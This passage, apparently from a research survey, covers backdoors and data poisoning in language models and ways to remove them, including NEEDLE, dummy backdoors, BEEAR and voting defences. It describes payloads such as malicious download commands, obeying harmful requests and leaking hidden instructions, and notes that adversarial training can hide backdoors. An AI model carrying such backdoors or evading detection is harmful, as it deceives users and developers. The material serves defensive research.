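Graf and colleagues tested poison without a trigger and got more encouraging results. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with added comments that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured the effect by comparing the probability of an answer favouring the attacker's company with the probability of the same answer with the names swapped. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples, going through the data twice, and measured again.

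With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the shift towards the attacker's company, compared with a clean model of the same size, was:

| Model size | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
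| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

All the pretrained models learned the preference about equally well, but the same fine-tuning removed more of it from the larger ones. The shifts that remain in the two largest models may be partly due to chance, since the test had only 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies. After fine-tuning, the largest model had a shift of 2.3 points with a hundredth of the poison, almost the same as with the full amount.

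The format of the poison also made a difference. These figures come from comments laid out as chats, with labels for the user and the assistant. Without the labels, the smallest model kept about half of its shift and the largest kept none. Each comment was still a question followed by an answer, unlike the prose that worked so well for Hu and colleagues.

### Why the two size trends point in opposite directions

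Unlike a false belief, a backdoor depends on a trigger. Fine-tuning on chats changes how a model answers questions in general, which could include questions about companies, but the chats rarely contain a particular trigger. Larger models also tend to learn more from the same examples, so they might lose more of a false belief during fine-tuning while keeping a backdoor whose trigger never appears in those examples.

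This cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found that false beliefs survived both supervised fine-tuning and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They saw no clear relationship between model size and whether the poison persisted, except that larger models leaked more of their private prompts.

Part of the contrast may come from how the researchers measured the effect. Graf and colleagues tested each pretrained model in the same format as its poison, then tested the fine-tuned model in its new chat format. Some of the drop could come from the change of format, and the belief may partly remain. Hu and colleagues used the agent's chat format throughout, which made their pretrained models look nearly harmless and made fine-tuning appear to strengthen the backdoor.

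The tasks also differ in difficulty. Even a tiny model can give one company's name a higher probability than another's, but the agent had to write out a complete working command. Hu and colleagues may have measured higher success in larger models partly because those models are better at writing such commands. Single-attempt success with the file path also rose with size, from 0.7% to 10.9% to 50.9%, so allowing 32 attempts doesn't fully explain the increase.

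Another possible cause is repetition. Graf and colleagues made the poison for each pair of companies from only 40 short texts. If the poison made up 0.1% of the largest model's training data, each text would appear roughly 25,000 times. A model may memorize text repeated this often without learning to apply its claims in other settings. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately varied their documents.

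The amount of fine-tuning is harder to compare. Hu and colleagues trained on their examples five times and Graf and colleagues only twice, so extra training is less likely to explain why the belief faded. But the two studies used different examples, and Graf and colleagues adjusted the weights in larger steps. The models overlap in size only between about 0.6 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, so both trends could hold within their own ranges. Separating these causes would require planting a backdoor and a false belief in the same models, then giving them the same post-training and the same kind of test.

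### When a backdoor seems to disappear

Clean post-training sometimes stops a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one during supervised fine-tuning in models of 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. The trigger was an ordinary sentence that, when added to the end of a harmful request, made the model obey instead of refusing. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples (about 90) was enough to make the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. After either clean DPO or clean reinforcement learning with PPO, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero at every model size.

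The DPO formula may explain why this worked when the post-training by Hu and colleagues did not. The clean preference data consisted largely of harmful requests with a harmless answer preferred over a worse one. The backdoor made the model obey such requests, so the training made its payload less likely even though the trigger was absent. Hu and colleagues trained their agents on many normal command-line tasks, but their preference pairs were about safety in conversation and did not include the malicious command as a rejected answer. This explanation would also fit the failure of the harmful-request attack by Zhang and colleagues, although nobody has tested it directly.

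Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean training only deactivated the backdoor. Their evidence comes from PPO, a training method in which a second model scores answers. They reversed 5% of the preferences used to train the scoring model. This poison almost never produced a successful attack on its own, but it did in models that already had the backdoor, except the smallest.

That shows two weak attacks can add up, which is a good reason to test the whole training process together. It doesn't show that a dormant backdoor came back, because the models went straight from poisoned fine-tuning to poisoned PPO, and the second round of poison may only have stopped the backdoor from fading. The researchers ran a better test by putting a clean DPO stage between the two poisoned stages. The later poison could not bring the backdoor back, so clean DPO seems to have removed most of it, at least in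 the one model they tried.

Training on an unrelated task was less effective in *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), where the trigger is the length of the input rather than any particular words. The researchers fine-tuned a model on coding examples so that it revealed its developer's hidden instructions whenever the input was long enough. It did this nearly every time when the input was well above the chosen length. They then fine-tuned the model on the unrelated task of sorting news articles by topic.

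The attack still succeeded about 40% of the time after the new training. The model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, almost the same as a clean model given the same training (91.68%), so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor. The length threshold in the earlier leakage tests was only 64 tokens. If it was the same here, some of the news articles were probably long enough to meet it. The new training may therefore have included triggered inputs with normal answers and still not removed the backdoor.

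These two studies planted their backdoors during fine-tuning, so neither shows how long a backdoor from poisoned web data would last. How fast a backdoor weakens at first is also a poor predictor of how strong it will be later. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, one version of their language-switching backdoor initially weakened faster than another but was stronger after 3,000 steps.

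### Using clean fine-tuning as a repair

A developer that finds a backdoor in a finished assistant has usually already put the model through all three stages of post-training. Further training of the same kind is unlikely to help much. In the largest models that Hu and colleagues trained, DPO and reinforcement learning together changed the file path's success rate over 32 attempts from 92.0% to 92.7%.

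The results of Graf and colleagues give more reason to try further training when the poison is a false belief. Without knowing a trigger, the developer can check whether the model's answers about the subject change after the training. It should ask in several formats and wordings, since a belief that seems to have gone in one may still appear in another.

Fine-tuning has a better chance against a backdoor if the developer knows the payload, because the developer can then write examples that show the payload as the wrong answer. This is closer to training designed to remove a backdoor than to ordinary post-training. A developer who knows neither the trigger nor the payload can only hope that fine-tuning happens to weaken the backdoor.

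## Removing a backdoor directly from the weights

Clean fine-tuning weakens a backdoor only as a side effect, but other repairs target the backdoor itself. Like clean fine-tuning, they don't require the poisoned documents, so the developer in the invented case could start without finding any of the 2,500. Some require the developer to know the trigger, others require it to know what kind of harm to expect, and a few are meant to work without either.

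### Training the model to ignore a known trigger

A developer that has recovered the trigger can insert it into ordinary prompts, pair each prompt with a normal answer, and fine-tune the model on these pairs. This teaches the model to ignore the trigger. Researchers call this method overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT).

Kim and colleagues tested it on twelve backdoored models, six based on Gemma 3 and six on Qwen3, each with about 4 billion parameters. The trigger was either the word BadMagic or a phrase giving the current year. The payload was an insult, a false refusal, or a secret key written into code. They trained each model five times on the same 100 triggered examples, then tested it with one answer per prompt. For insults and false refusals, attack success fell from at least 97.5% to at most 1%. The secret key still appeared in 84% to 91.5% of answers to triggered coding requests.

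The choice of examples probably explains this failure. The secret-key backdoors activated only on coding requests, and the models had already learned to respond normally to other requests containing the trigger. The 100 repair examples came from a collection of general instructions, so most of them taught the models nothing new. Coding requests containing the trigger might have worked better, but a developer would have to know that the backdoor affects code to choose them.

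Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, used a similar repair on web text. They inserted the trigger into 1% of the texts and left the original continuation in place. Twenty training steps were enough to suppress the backdoor they targeted. Those steps used about 84 million tokens, including around 200 triggered texts, which is very little compared with pretraining.

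Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves without the trigger. After OSFT removed the false refusals, the models gave harmful answers to 19–23% of harmful requests, up from 1–7%. Part of this rise may come from removing the backdoor, because a backdoor that produces refusals can also make the model refuse more often when the trigger is absent.

### How NEEDLE edits the weights

Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, needs no further training. Each layer of a language model adds vectors to an internal state, which it passes to the next layer. The vectors it can add are the columns of its two output matrices. The researchers found that a trigger moves the state largely in one direction. If no output matrix can add anything in that direction, the payload should no longer appear.

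The difficulty is that the backdoor's direction overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. NEEDLE therefore protects those while it removes the backdoor:

1. **Find the backdoor direction, b.** The model answers 100 prompts with the trigger and the same 100 without it. The researchers average the activations over each set of answers and subtract the normal average from the triggered one. They remove any part of the difference that points along the normal average, then scale the result to length 1.
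2. **Find the refusal directions, R.** They compare 100 refusals of harmful requests with 100 answers that comply. The average difference gives one direction, and the main variations among the pairs give three more. These four directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, are the columns of R.
3. **Edit the output matrix, W.** They subtract the backdoor from W along a direction that leaves refusal alone.
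4. **Correct the drift and move on.** Edits in earlier layers change what later layers receive. After each edit, the researchers adjust one of the layer's matrices to bring refusal back to its original level, then continue with the next layer. They edit layers 12 to 34.

The edit in the third step is

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖², where u = (I − RRᵀ)b

W′ is the edited matrix. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so bᵀW measures how far each column of W points in the backdoor direction. RRᵀb is the part of b that lies in the refusal directions. The identity matrix I leaves a vector unchanged, so u is b with that part removed. Dividing by ‖u‖², the squared length of u, makes the subtraction exactly large enough to cancel the backdoor.

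In a two-dimensional example, let b = (0.6, 0.8), let the only refusal direction be R = (1, 0), and let one column of W be (1, 2). The calculation then goes as follows:

- The column's backdoor component is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2.
- The refusal part of b is (0.6, 0), which leaves u = (0, 0.8) and ‖u‖² = 0.64.
- The amount to subtract is (0, 0.8) × 2.2/0.64 = (0, 2.75).
- The edited column is (1, 2) − (0, 2.75) = (1, −0.75).

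The new backdoor component is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, and the refusal component is still 1. Plain removal would subtract 2.2 × b, or (1.32, 1.76), and leave (−0.32, 0.24). That also makes the backdoor component zero, but it changes the refusal component from 1 to −0.32, so this column would push the model slightly away from refusing.

Protecting refusal requires a larger change to the column, 2.75 instead of 2.2. The more b overlaps with the refusal directions, the shorter u becomes and the larger the edit has to be. If b lay entirely within them, u would be zero and the formula would fail.

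### What NEEDLE removed and what it missed

NEEDLE removed the secret-key backdoors, with no successes in 200 triggered prompts for any of the four models. For this test, Kim and colleagues estimated b from coding requests, while the OSFT examples were general instructions, so some of NEEDLE's advantage may come from better-chosen prompts.

False refusals were harder to remove, as the geometry suggests, because the payload is itself a refusal. To estimate b for these backdoors, the researchers placed the same normal answer after both the triggered and the untriggered prompt. On the two Qwen models, 11.5% and 15.5% of triggered prompts still produced a false refusal, compared with 0.5% after OSFT.

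When the backdoor was removed from one Gemma model without protecting any refusal directions, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by 14.0 percentage points. The increase was 11.6 points when one refusal direction was protected, and 5.8 points with the full method, which protects several. Editing the early layers as well removed what was left of the backdoor, but general performance then fell by about 4%.

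Harmful answers fell by an average of 3.7 points across all six Qwen models after NEEDLE, but only because one model improved by 28.5 points. Harmful answers rose by an average of 1.2 points across the other five, with three models giving more and two giving slightly fewer.

In another check, Kim and colleagues translated b into words and got fragments of the trigger, as well as terms related to the payload, such as "stupid" for an insult and "KEY" for a secret key. This is good evidence that the edit removed something specific to the backdoor.

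NEEDLE's main limitation is that it needs the trigger. An approximate trigger, such as those Microsoft's scanner often finds, might be enough if it reliably activates the backdoor, but Kim and colleagues tested only exact triggers. The payload also has to appear often enough to affect the average activations. With the rare-string backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, averaging over all the agent's answers would mostly measure normal behaviour, so a developer would first have to collect the few answers that contain the malicious command.

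### Searching for the internal shift instead of the trigger

A developer that does not know the trigger may still know which behavior to look for, such as writing insecure code or obeying harmful requests. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use that knowledge to look for the backdoor inside the model. They noticed that very different triggers each shifted the activations in a fairly uniform direction. They therefore search for a single shift δ that makes the model misbehave on many prompts, rather than searching through possible trigger strings.

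The method alternates between two optimizations. The first leaves the weights alone and finds the shift:

δ* minimizes the average of L(x, δ, y_harm) − L(x, δ, y_safe)

Here x is a prompt, and L is low when the model is likely to give the stated answer after the shift δ is added to its activations. Minimizing the difference makes the harmful answer y_harm likely and the safe answer y_safe unlikely. For harmful requests, y_harm can be just the word "Sure".

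The second optimization keeps the shift in place and changes the weights θ:

θ* minimizes the average of L(x, δ*, y_safe) + the average of L(x_p, 0, y_p)

The first term trains the model to answer safely despite the shift. The second preserves its normal answers y_p to ordinary prompts x_p, with no shift added. The developer repeats both until the model's performance on separate test prompts stabilizes.

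Zeng and colleagues tested eight backdoors and report large reductions in backdoor behaviour without a loss of helpfulness. Insecure code was the hardest to define, because a developer needs examples of both the secure and insecure versions. For the defence, the researchers set aside 5% of the data they had used to train that backdoored model. A real developer would probably have examples that match the attack less closely.

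### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to use knowledge of the likely harm. Defenders plant a second, dummy backdoor with a trigger they choose, then train the model to ignore that trigger. If both backdoors depend on the same internal changes, removing the dummy should weaken the unknown one too.

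To test that assumption, they measured the average change that a trigger t makes to the activations h:

change(t) = average over x of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

They then compared pairs of triggers by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. All the triggers made a model obey harmful requests, but they took three forms: an inserted string, a style such as Shakespeare's, or a particular sentence structure. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same form scored 0.8 to 1.0, and triggers of different forms mostly scored 0.6 to 0.8.

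Similar answers alone might produce similar activations, so the team also used GCG to make strings that cause harmful answers without a backdoor. Even when the answers closely matched, the activations from the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled those from the GCG strings. This supports the idea of a shared mechanism but doesn't prove it, because the comparison used only 16 prompts.

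To repair the model, the defender first plants a dummy trigger, the word BadMagic. This involves fine-tuning the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the word, paired with harmful answers, and on harmful requests without it, paired with refusals. The defender then fine-tunes the model to refuse 200 requests containing BadMagic. In a Llama model whose real trigger was a Shakespearean style, this reduced attack success from 92.9% to 7.1%, measured on one answer to each of 99 prompts. Fine-tuning on refusals without first planting the dummy trigger left attack success at 87.9%.

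Some of the unknown backdoors already resembled the dummy. In a Llama model poisoned with a random string, the dummy's trigger, BadMagic, worked on a third of harmful requests before anyone had planted it. The repair also worked on models whose triggers were styles or sentence structures, even though BadMagic had hardly affected them. In one model, the repair removed three unknown backdoors at once.

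The approach barely worked when the two backdoors had different purposes. A dummy that produced insults hardly weakened a backdoor that made the model obey harmful requests. A developer could plant one dummy for each harm it can think of, but Iwahana and colleagues did not test this, and they warn that it might make the model less useful.

### When removing one trigger also removes others

Bouger and colleagues gave models eight backdoors at once and removed them one at a time. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Two switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two changed all letters to upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

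In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the letter-case backdoors. Training on the same amount of clean text left all the backdoors intact. However, the fixed-sentence backdoors still worked almost every time after backdoors from other groups were removed. The researchers suggest that fixed sentences may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism.

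To explain the pattern, they compared how much each removal changed the activations in every part of the model. Their measure adds up the differences between two removals:

distance(i, j) = Σ |d_i(l) − d_j(l)|

where d_i(l) is the average change that removing backdoor i makes to part l, measured on texts that contain the trigger for backdoor j. When the distance fell below a certain level, the second backdoor stopped working quite suddenly. In this Llama model, the distance and the remaining attack success had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together.

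This supports the idea that backdoors share mechanisms. But a developer cannot use the measure to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires the other backdoor's trigger and a model that no longer has that backdoor.

The matching triggers may also have made the task easier, because the models could have learned to ignore any sequence of three odd words. When Bouger and colleagues replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji backdoor weakened the French one. These two backdoors had not strongly affected each other even when both triggers were words, so the test doesn't show how much the form of the trigger matters.

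### Methods that need no knowledge of the attack

CROW, a method by Min and others, assumes that a trigger disrupts the normally smooth progression of activations from one layer to the next. The developer fine-tunes the model on a small set of clean examples and adds a penalty for abrupt changes:

loss = ordinary loss + α × average of [1 − cos(h_l, h_(l+1))]

Here h_l and h_(l+1) are the activations in neighbouring layers, cos is their cosine similarity, and α sets the strength of the penalty. CROW also slightly disturbs the input during training, so that the layers stay consistent when it contains something unusual.

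A high penalty can harm legitimate processing, since layers have to change the activations to do useful work. In Kim and colleagues' tests, CROW nearly removed most of the Gemma backdoors but reduced those models' general performance by 14.8%. The share of harmful requests they answered also rose by 19.8 percentage points on average.

Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim's *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (2026) describes BD-VAX, a method that learns what backdoors have in common. Li and Kim tested it with six pairs of specially trained models. One model in each pair learned from 500 clean examples, and the other also learned from 500 examples of an invented backdoor. Changes that recur across the pairs point to the parts of the model that backdoors tend to use. The developer suppresses those parts in the suspect model, then fine-tunes it on 200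 clean examples.

BD-VAX worked well against the insult backdoors, leaving attack success at 15% or less. With the false-refusal backdoors, attack success ranged from 3% to 96.5%, and with the secret-key backdoors, from 12.5% to 74%. The invented backdoors seem to have resembled some real ones much more than others.

Two related methods use extra models. *Lethe* (2025) trains a model on a small amount of clean data and merges its weights with the suspect model's. *Plato's Form* (2026) builds a typical backdoor pattern from pairs of clean and backdoored models, finds the layers where the suspect model matches it, and suppresses only the matching parts. The paper reports that this balances removing the backdoor and keeping the model useful better than six other methods do.

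### The results side by side

The table lists each test separately because the same method can perform very differently when different researchers test it. Kim and colleagues' figures are averages over six backdoors, with Gemma listed before Qwen. Iwahana and colleagues' helpfulness scores run from 0 to 10. Both teams, and Bouger and colleagues, allowed one answer per prompt.

| Method | What the defender must know | Models | Attack success before and after | Change in normal performance |
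|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE, tested by Kim and colleagues | Trigger | Gemma 3 4B; Qwen3 4B | 99.5% to 1.7%; 99.1% to 5.0% | 0.5% lower; 0.7% lower |
| OSFT, same test | Trigger | Same | 99.5% to 29.4%; 99.1% to 29.6% | 0.7% higher; 1.9% higher |
| Clean fine-tuning, same test | Nothing | Same | 99.5% to 69.3%; 99.1% to 65.4% | 0.8% higher; 2.0% higher |
| CROW, same test | Nothing | Same | 99.5% to 5.0%; 99.1% to 63.3% | 14.8% lower; 4.5% lower |
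| BD-VAX, same test | Nothing | Same | 99.5% to 37.6%; 99.1% to 27.8% | 1.6% higher; 3.9% higher |
| BEEAR, tested by Zeng and colleagues | Kind of harm | Llama 2 7B; Mistral 7B | Over 95% to under 1%; 47% to 0% | No loss of helpfulness reported |
| Dummy backdoor, tested by Iwahana and colleagues | Kind of harm | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B | 55–93% to 0–7% | Helpfulness from 0.6 lower to 0.2 higher |
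| BEEAR, same test | Kind of harm | Llama 3.1 8B | 78–93% to 8–59% | Helpfulness 0.5 to 3.7 lower |
| CROW, same test | Nothing | Llama 3.1 8B | 78–93% to 76–91% | Helpfulness from 0.15 lower to 0.1 higher |
| Removing one trigger to suppress others, tested by Bouger and colleagues | One trigger in the model | Llama 3.1 8B | Near zero for some other backdoors; fixed sentences almost unchanged | Benchmarks at most 0.5 points lower |

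BEEAR performed very well in its designers' tests but much worse in tests by Iwahana and colleagues. On one model they tested, it reduced the attack success rate to 8% but also cut the helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59. Iwahana and colleagues ran the published code on a newer Llama model and generally did not tune the settings of any method, which may have put BEEAR at a disadvantage.

CROW's results also varied between teams. It removed more backdoors but did more damage in Kim and colleagues' tests than in Iwahana and colleagues' tests. This could be because Kim and colleagues changed the weights in steps ten times as large. The two teams also used different backdoors and models. Each team found that its own method worked best, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

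### Measuring what a repair costs

Several repairs appear to improve normal performance, which can happen if planting the backdoor damaged the model and fine-tuning then reversed some of the damage. The Qwen models with insult backdoors averaged about 64% on general benchmarks, while the other Qwen models averaged about 70%. BD-VAX raised the insult models to 69% and the others only to between 70% and 72%.

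*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) shows how much undertraining can distort the measured effect of repairs on image classifiers. In models without a working backdoor that the original training settings had left undertrained, three repairs based on fine-tuning raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 percentage points. With better training settings, the same repairs lowered accuracy by 0.78 points, so the earlier gain came from the models' undertrained starting point rather than from removing a backdoor.

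Xu and colleagues make no claim about language models, but the same control would be useful there. Researchers would train a second model in the same way but without the poison, then repair both. The tests in *Plato's Form* included clean models, which reportedly kept their normal performance. A developer that can't be sure its model is poisoned needs to know how the repair affects a clean one.

### Backdoors learned in pretraining

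Most of these tests used backdoors from fine-tuning, where poison is much more concentrated than in a web crawl. Kim and colleagues poisoned between one sixth and one half of the examples in their training sets, and usually trained only a small set of added matrices (LoRA). These backdoors may be easier to remove because they are recent and involve limited changes. NEEDLE also worked on two models in which the researchers had trained all the weights, leaving attack success at 5% and 2%, which partly addresses this concern.

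Iwahana and colleagues mixed 200 poisoned examples with roughly 20,000 clean ones and also trained mainly with LoRA. The backdoors that Zeng and colleagues studied came from poisoned fine-tuning and from preference training. None of these setups resembles pretraining on trillions of tokens that include a few hundred poisoned documents, followed by a full round of post-training.

The best evidence about pretraining comes from Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers deliberately poisoned the pretraining data with triggers that switch the output to French or German. When Bouger and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model to ignore one of these triggers, the other stopped working too. They also planted a lowercase backdoor later, and removing it weakened both of the original backdoors. This second experiment is close to what a defender would do with a dummy backdoor,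 and it shows that removing one backdoor can weaken others learned in pretraining.

Language switching may be an unusually easy case for this method, though. Earlier research that Bouger and colleagues cite found that Gaperon's triggers largely activate the parts of the model that normally control its output language, so two language triggers are likely to share a mechanism. A backdoor that downloads a malicious script may depend on different parts. The tests also used base models, so they don't show whether the method works on a backdoor that has survived post-training, like the one in Hu and colleagues' agent.

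### Attackers who expect the repair

An attacker who knows how a defence works may design a backdoor to avoid it. *Plato's Form* reports success against such adaptive attacks. Kim and colleagues did not test NEEDLE against them, nor did Iwahana and colleagues test their dummy method. Bouger and colleagues point out that an attacker could look for backdoors whose removal changes the model in unusual ways, so that removing common backdoors would leave them intact.

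Someone who only publishes web pages would find this difficult, but could still choose the trigger and payload. In Bouger and colleagues' tests, a fixed sentence survived the removal of other types of backdoor, although nobody had designed it to. An attacker could also choose a harm the developer is unlikely to think of, which would defeat a dummy backdoor planted for a different purpose.

### False beliefs have no trigger to remove

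None of these results shows that a method can repair belief manipulation. NEEDLE needs answers with and without a trigger, and a false belief appears in both. Dummy backdoors and the removal of related triggers both train the model to ignore an input feature, which does not help if the model gives the false answer to everyone. *Plato's Form* reports tests on "triggerless" backdoors, but these tests are weak evidence about false beliefs because that label can cover backdoors activated by a topic instead of an inserted string.

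A developer that knows what the false claim is has simpler options, such as fine-tuning the model on correct answers or editing the claim directly. ROME, the editing method used to create PoisonGPT, could in principle replace a false claim with the correct one. A learned preference for one company is harder to edit because it can affect answers to many different questions, and correcting one answer may leave the rest unchanged.

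## Testing a repair and limiting harm from what remains

A developer who knows a backdoor's trigger can test a repaired model by putting the trigger into many prompts and counting how often the payload appears. A count of zero is encouraging, but how strong this evidence is depends on how many prompts the developer tried and whether other triggers exist.

### What a clean test result means

Suppose the payload appears in none of 1,000 independent trials. The backdoor could still work occasionally. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper about small clinical trials, gives the upper limit on the true rate when a test finds no cases:

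p_max = 1 − α^(1/n)

Here n is the number of trials, and α is 0.05 for a 95% confidence limit. With 1,000 trials the limit is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, 1,000 trials would produce at least one case more than 95% of the time.

That limit is for a single attempt, and attackers often get more. At a rate of 0.3%, the chance of at least one success in 32 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.003)^32 ≈ 9%

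To bring this below 1%, the developer would need about 9,500 trials in which the payload never appeared.

Many published tests are much smaller. When Kim and colleagues used NEEDLE on the secret-key backdoors, each repaired model passed on all 200 triggered prompts. By the same formula, each could still fail on up to 1.5% of attempts, which would give an attacker up to a 38% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts. The backdoors may well be gone, but 200 prompts are too few to rule out success by an attacker who can keep trying.

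A small test can pass even an unrepaired model. The agent that Hu and colleagues poisoned with 2,500 documents issued the malicious command in about one in 1,400 triggered attempts. A test with one attempt at each of 1,000 prompts would have missed the command about half the time.

Repeating a few prompts is a poor substitute for trying new ones. If a trigger always works on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, a test of 1,000 different prompts would almost certainly reveal it. Trying 31 prompts 32 times each takes about as much work but has a 73% chance of missing it.

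A test should report both how often a backdoor works per attempt and how often it works at least once in several attempts, because the two measures can rank repairs differently. Suppose one repair leaves a backdoor that always works on 5% of prompts and never on the rest, while another leaves one that works 1% of the time on every prompt. The second repair is safer for a user who meets the trigger once. With 32 attempts at each prompt, however, the first backdoor succeeds on 5% of prompts and the second on 28%, so the first repair is safer against an attacker who can keep trying.

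For a model with millions of users, even 9,500 trials may be too few. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each prompt's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, instead of only counting how often it appears. They found that the highest probability in a set of prompts rises predictably as the set grows, which let them forecast rare failures for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The forecast still depends on the test prompts resembling the ones users will send, and it has little to extrapolate from if none of the test prompts contains the trigger.

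### When a failed search looks like a cure

These figures cover only the triggers that were tested. A developer that doesn't know the trigger has to search for prompts that cause the bad behaviour. It may then train the model to behave well on those prompts, a method called adversarial training.

Hubinger and others found in *Sleeper Agents* that adversarial training can teach a model to recognize its trigger more exactly, which leaves the backdoor in place but harder to find. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) likewise concludes that adversarial training hides backdoors rather than removing them. A fuzzy backdoor also responds to strings that resemble its trigger, and a search is likely to find those strings first. Training on them could stop the model from responding to them but leave the exact trigger working. The developer could then repeat the search,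 find nothing and wrongly conclude that the model is repaired.

How much comfort to take from a failed search depends on how often it finds backdoors that are really there. If P is the chance that a backdoor remains before the search, d is the share of such backdoors that the search finds, and there are no false alarms, the chance afterwards is

P·(1 − d) / (P·(1 − d) + 1 − P)

This example assumes that P, the chance that the model has a backdoor, is 10% before a search. A search that finds 88% of backdoors, the rate Microsoft's scanner achieved on its main test models, would lower that chance to 1.3% if it found nothing. If adversarial training had cut the search's detection rate to 10%, finding nothing would lower the chance only to 9%.

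A developer can check for this by planting its own backdoor in a copy of the model and giving that copy the same adversarial training. If the new backdoor still works but the search no longer finds it, then finding nothing in the real model is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. Searching with a second method that wasn't used in the training also helps.

### What a reviewer should ask for

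Someone reviewing a repair should ask for several tests besides the original trigger:

| Check | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Variants of the trigger | Hu and colleagues' largest agent responded to new file paths as often as to those in the poison |
| The trigger in different places | The rare string worked on 10.5% of prompts inside a message or log, and on 12.5% at a random position in the request |
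| Other prompts that might cause the same behaviour | The model may have a second trigger, or may have learned the behaviour more generally |
| General ability | A repair can damage skills that have nothing to do with the backdoor |
| Safety behaviour | Kim and colleagues found that removing a backdoor without protecting refusal made a model answer more harmful requests |
| The same tests after any fine-tuning or compression | Clean fine-tuning raised the rare string's success in the largest agent from 0.4% to 13.1% |

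The figures for the rare string and the file paths come from tests that allowed 32 attempts per prompt. Compression, like fine-tuning, changes the weights, so testing the full-size model isn't enough to tell how the compressed one behaves.

A reviewer also needs to know what counted as a successful attack. Hu and colleagues counted any command that downloaded a file from the attacker's address and ran it, whatever options the command used. They had another model check a sample of these commands, and it judged that 98.5% of those triggered by the file path and 93.7% of those triggered by the rare string would work. A test that looked for one exact command could miss slightly different versions and make a repair seem better than it is.

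The test should include controls. Hu and colleagues replaced the trigger with a neutral identifier, leaving the surrounding text unchanged, and also gave prompts containing the trigger to unpoisoned models. If the payload appears in either control, the trigger may not be the cause.

Standard benchmarks can miss changes in how a repaired model answers normal prompts. Kim and colleagues therefore measured KL divergence, which compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after the repair. In its usual form it is

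KL = Σ p(v)·log(p(v)/q(v))

where p(v) is the probability of token v before the repair, q(v) is its probability afterwards, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. It is zero if nothing has changed. NEEDLE had the lowest KL divergence of the repairs they compared. A low value is a good sign after removing a backdoor, but a repaired false belief should change the answers on that subject, so those prompts need a separate test.

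### Guarantees from voting

A developer can also limit in advance how much harm a few poisoned documents can do. Like SISA, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data and trains one classifier on each part. The classifiers then vote. A hash of each document determines which part it goes into, so adding a document doesn't move the others. One poisoned document can therefore change only one classifier's vote.

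Suppose 11 classifiers vote on whether an email is spam, and the result is 8 to 3. In the worst case, the first poisoned document changes this to 7–4, the second to 6–5 and the third to 5–6. The answer is therefore safe against any two added documents, whatever they contain. In general, leaving ties aside, the number of documents that the vote can tolerate is

(n_1 − n_2)/2, rounded down

where n_1 and n_2 are the votes for the most popular and second most popular answers. Editing an existing document counts as two changes, because the new version may land in a different share.

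The developer doesn't have to find the poison or know the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, because the classifiers vote on the same input that contains the trigger.

As with SISA, the main drawback is that each classifier learns from less data. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, Levine and Feizi's method reached 70.2% accuracy using 50 shares, and at least half of its test answers were correct and guaranteed to stay so if up to nine training images were added or removed. With 250 shares, accuracy fell to 55.7%, and the guarantee fell to five images because the classifiers agreed less often. The method worked much better on simple handwritten digits, where 1,200 shares gave 95.9% accuracy and a guarantee against 448 added or removed images.

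Running many models also takes time. Wang and Feizi reduced the work by making each classifier narrower. Training 16 of them took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large classifier, but classifying 50,000 images took 119 seconds instead of 15.

In the invented case, a guarantee against all 2,500 poisoned documents would need about 5,000 models that all gave the same answer, since the method can tolerate at most half as many poisoned documents as there are models. If the documents average 1,000 tokens, each model would train on about 2 billion tokens. By the standard rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with only 100 million parameters, which is far too small for a capable assistant.

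The guarantee is pessimistic, though, because it assumes a single poisoned document can take over a model. If an attack needs many more, as in the SISA example with 100 shards, a vote may protect against far more poison than the guarantee covers.

### Why voting is harder with text

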